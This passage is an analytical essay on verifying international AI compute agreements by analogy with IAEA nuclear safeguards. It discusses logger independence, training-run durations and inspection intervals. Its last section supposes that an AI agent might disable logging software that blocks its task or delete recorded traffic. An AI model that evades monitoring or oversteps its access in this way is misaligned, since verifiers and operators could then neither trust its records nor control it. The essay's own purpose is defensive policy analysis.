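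Nuclear verification has also had to deal with ambiguous evidence, in harder cases than a spent-fuel pond. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could record a tremor accurately without showing whether it came from an underground explosion or an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States bargained over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

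Daley's main concern is that more detailed monitoring can make agreement harder. To settle doubts about a job, the verifier may ask how the chips are connected or how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments or how quickly a state could mobilize its computers in a crisis. The host state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. The state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from stored data. Daley therefore wants monitoring channels whose output the inspected side can check for leaks, but considers it unproven that they can work against a state.

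States could reduce the need for judgment by choosing rules that are easier for inspectors to check, such as limits on the connections between chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases such a limit on 2025 training methods, but newer methods weaken it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, and the distributed project INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that limits on connections are specific to how developers currently build AI. These simpler rules may therefore need frequent revision.

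### Loggers that depend on the operator's machines

An IAEA camera has its own sensor, keys and backup battery, and it can keep recording while the operator shuts down the plant's equipment. A logger inside a server depends on the operator's machine for its power, its information and often its clock. If the server's low-level software misreports what the chips are doing, the logger will sign a false record.

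Moving the logger away from the chips makes it more independent, but it also learns less:

| Position | What it can record | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Operations and the program running | The chip's design, manufacturer and internal software |
| On the network cable | Data entering and leaving | Complete cabling, and the operator's stored copy of the traffic |
| In the room or on the power supply | Presence of chips, power use, heat | Little apart from access and electricity |

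According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a state with specialized laboratories could open and alter individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be impractical. A more serious danger is a hidden function added during design or manufacture, because every chip would contain it. The IAEA can have outside experts examine one model of camera for weaknesses, but a comparable search of an AI chip would be far harder because the chip has tens of billions of transistors.

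Network taps avoid much of this problem because they sit outside the chips. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines taps with reruns of the recorded work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But the verifier still needs the operator to keep the traffic and supply it for checking.

The IAEA treats joint use as an exception that the head of its safeguards department must approve each time. Joint use would be normal in a data center, because almost every informative record would come from or pass through the operator's equipment. The operator would usually know what each logger had recorded, and the verifier would rarely have a second measurement of the same thing.

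Crude independent instruments would therefore be useful. If the log showed a server idle for a week while the verifier's own power meter showed it drawing full power, the verifier would know that either the log or the meter was wrong, and which server to inspect. The meter could not identify what the server was computing.

### Seven hours or a month

The time a training run takes depends on its size and the number of chips:

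time = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of NVIDIA's older H100 chip, the times are:

| Chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

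The last column is the level at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers. The calculation assumes that adding chips does not slow each one down. In practice, large clusters lose some speed because chips wait for one another, but newer chips are faster.

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within about a month. That would be barely soon enough to catch a run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips before it finished. With 100,000 chips, a developer could complete about a hundred such runs in a month. The imaginary data center, with 8,000 chips, would need 3.6 days for one run, so a manifest due at noon the next day would arrive before the run ended. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run that began at midnight could finish more than five hours before the manifest was due.

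Nuclear detection goals also depend on the state still having work to do after it diverts material. A finished model can be copied immediately. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied.

Brundage suggests that some dangerous steps might take even less time. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, whereas the corresponding time for some specific but important change in AI "could be hours, minutes, or even seconds." Brundage presents this as plausible and adds that the most dangerous activities might take months. The calculation supports the estimate of minutes, because adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is at most 10²², or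 about four minutes on 100,000 chips. A change that takes seconds would have to be something like switching off a safety feature, which a log of chip use might not show.

### Few large sites and fast checks

The sites where a forbidden run would take hours are also the hardest to hide, because they need tens of thousands of chips and enormous amounts of power. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide and compares them with the 2,900 inspections the IAEA carried out in one year. Even if the number of large data centers has grown several times since 2023, a verifier could concentrate its continuous monitoring on the largest. Brundage thinks it may be feasible to track the top ten data centers but much harder to track the top hundred or thousand.

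Smaller sites are more numerous, but a large training run takes longer there. The verifier could therefore set detection goals that allow less frequent checks at smaller sites, much as the IAEA sets different goals for different materials. A site with 100,000 chips might need hourly checks, while weekly checks might be enough for one with 1,000. However, an operator could combine small sites, and better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. The parties would have to shorten the intervals as that requirement fell.

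Computers can check the log's records as fast as they arrive. The imaginary data center produces 1,000 records a second, and a single modern processor core can check several thousand signatures in that time. Software could report a missing record or an unexpected burst of traffic within seconds, while an IAEA inspector may not see a camera's pictures for weeks.

This advantage is largest for simple checks. Rerunning a sampled computation takes roughly as much work as the original, and deciding whether it broke a rule may take longer still. Nuclear image review is also getting faster. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that, after long testing, Euratom inspectors are introducing software that learns to recognize objects in surveillance pictures, with human oversight. Brundage hopes more capable AI systems will be credible auditors for the harder judgments, but thinks nobody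 yet knows which risks this will work for.

A fast alarm also needs a fast response. Wasil notes that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, which would be too late for a seven-hour run. Daley's example agreement therefore requires developers to declare large runs in advance. The verifier could then treat heavy undeclared training traffic as a violation while it was still going on, without first establishing what the model was for.

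Another option is to stop the chips automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which each chip needs a regularly renewed license and drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when the license expires. The IAEA has no similar way to switch off a reactor. States that import chips would have good reason to refuse such a switch if another country controlled it. One idea is to require several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch, but it exists only in outline.

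### AI agents inside the monitored system

Spent fuel cannot interfere with the camera above it, but an AI agent may be able to act on the computers that monitor it. Agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent with administrator access to a server might disable logging software that was blocking its task, even if nobody at the company told it to.

A sealed logging unit with its own processor and keys would be much harder for an AI agent to alter than software on the server. The operator's stored traffic and manifest would be easier to alter, especially if the operator used AI agents to maintain the storage or write the manifest. The signed fingerprints would still reveal any change to the stored traffic.

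Responsibility for tampering would be harder to establish in a data center than in a nuclear plant. When someone cuts a cable in a nuclear plant, the verifier can ask the operator who was in the room. If an operator's AI agent deleted a week of recorded traffic, the operator might truthfully say that no employee ordered it, but a cheating operator could say the same. The agreement would probably have to hold the operator responsible for its agents' actions in either case, because otherwise an operator could blame any deliberate deletion on an agent.
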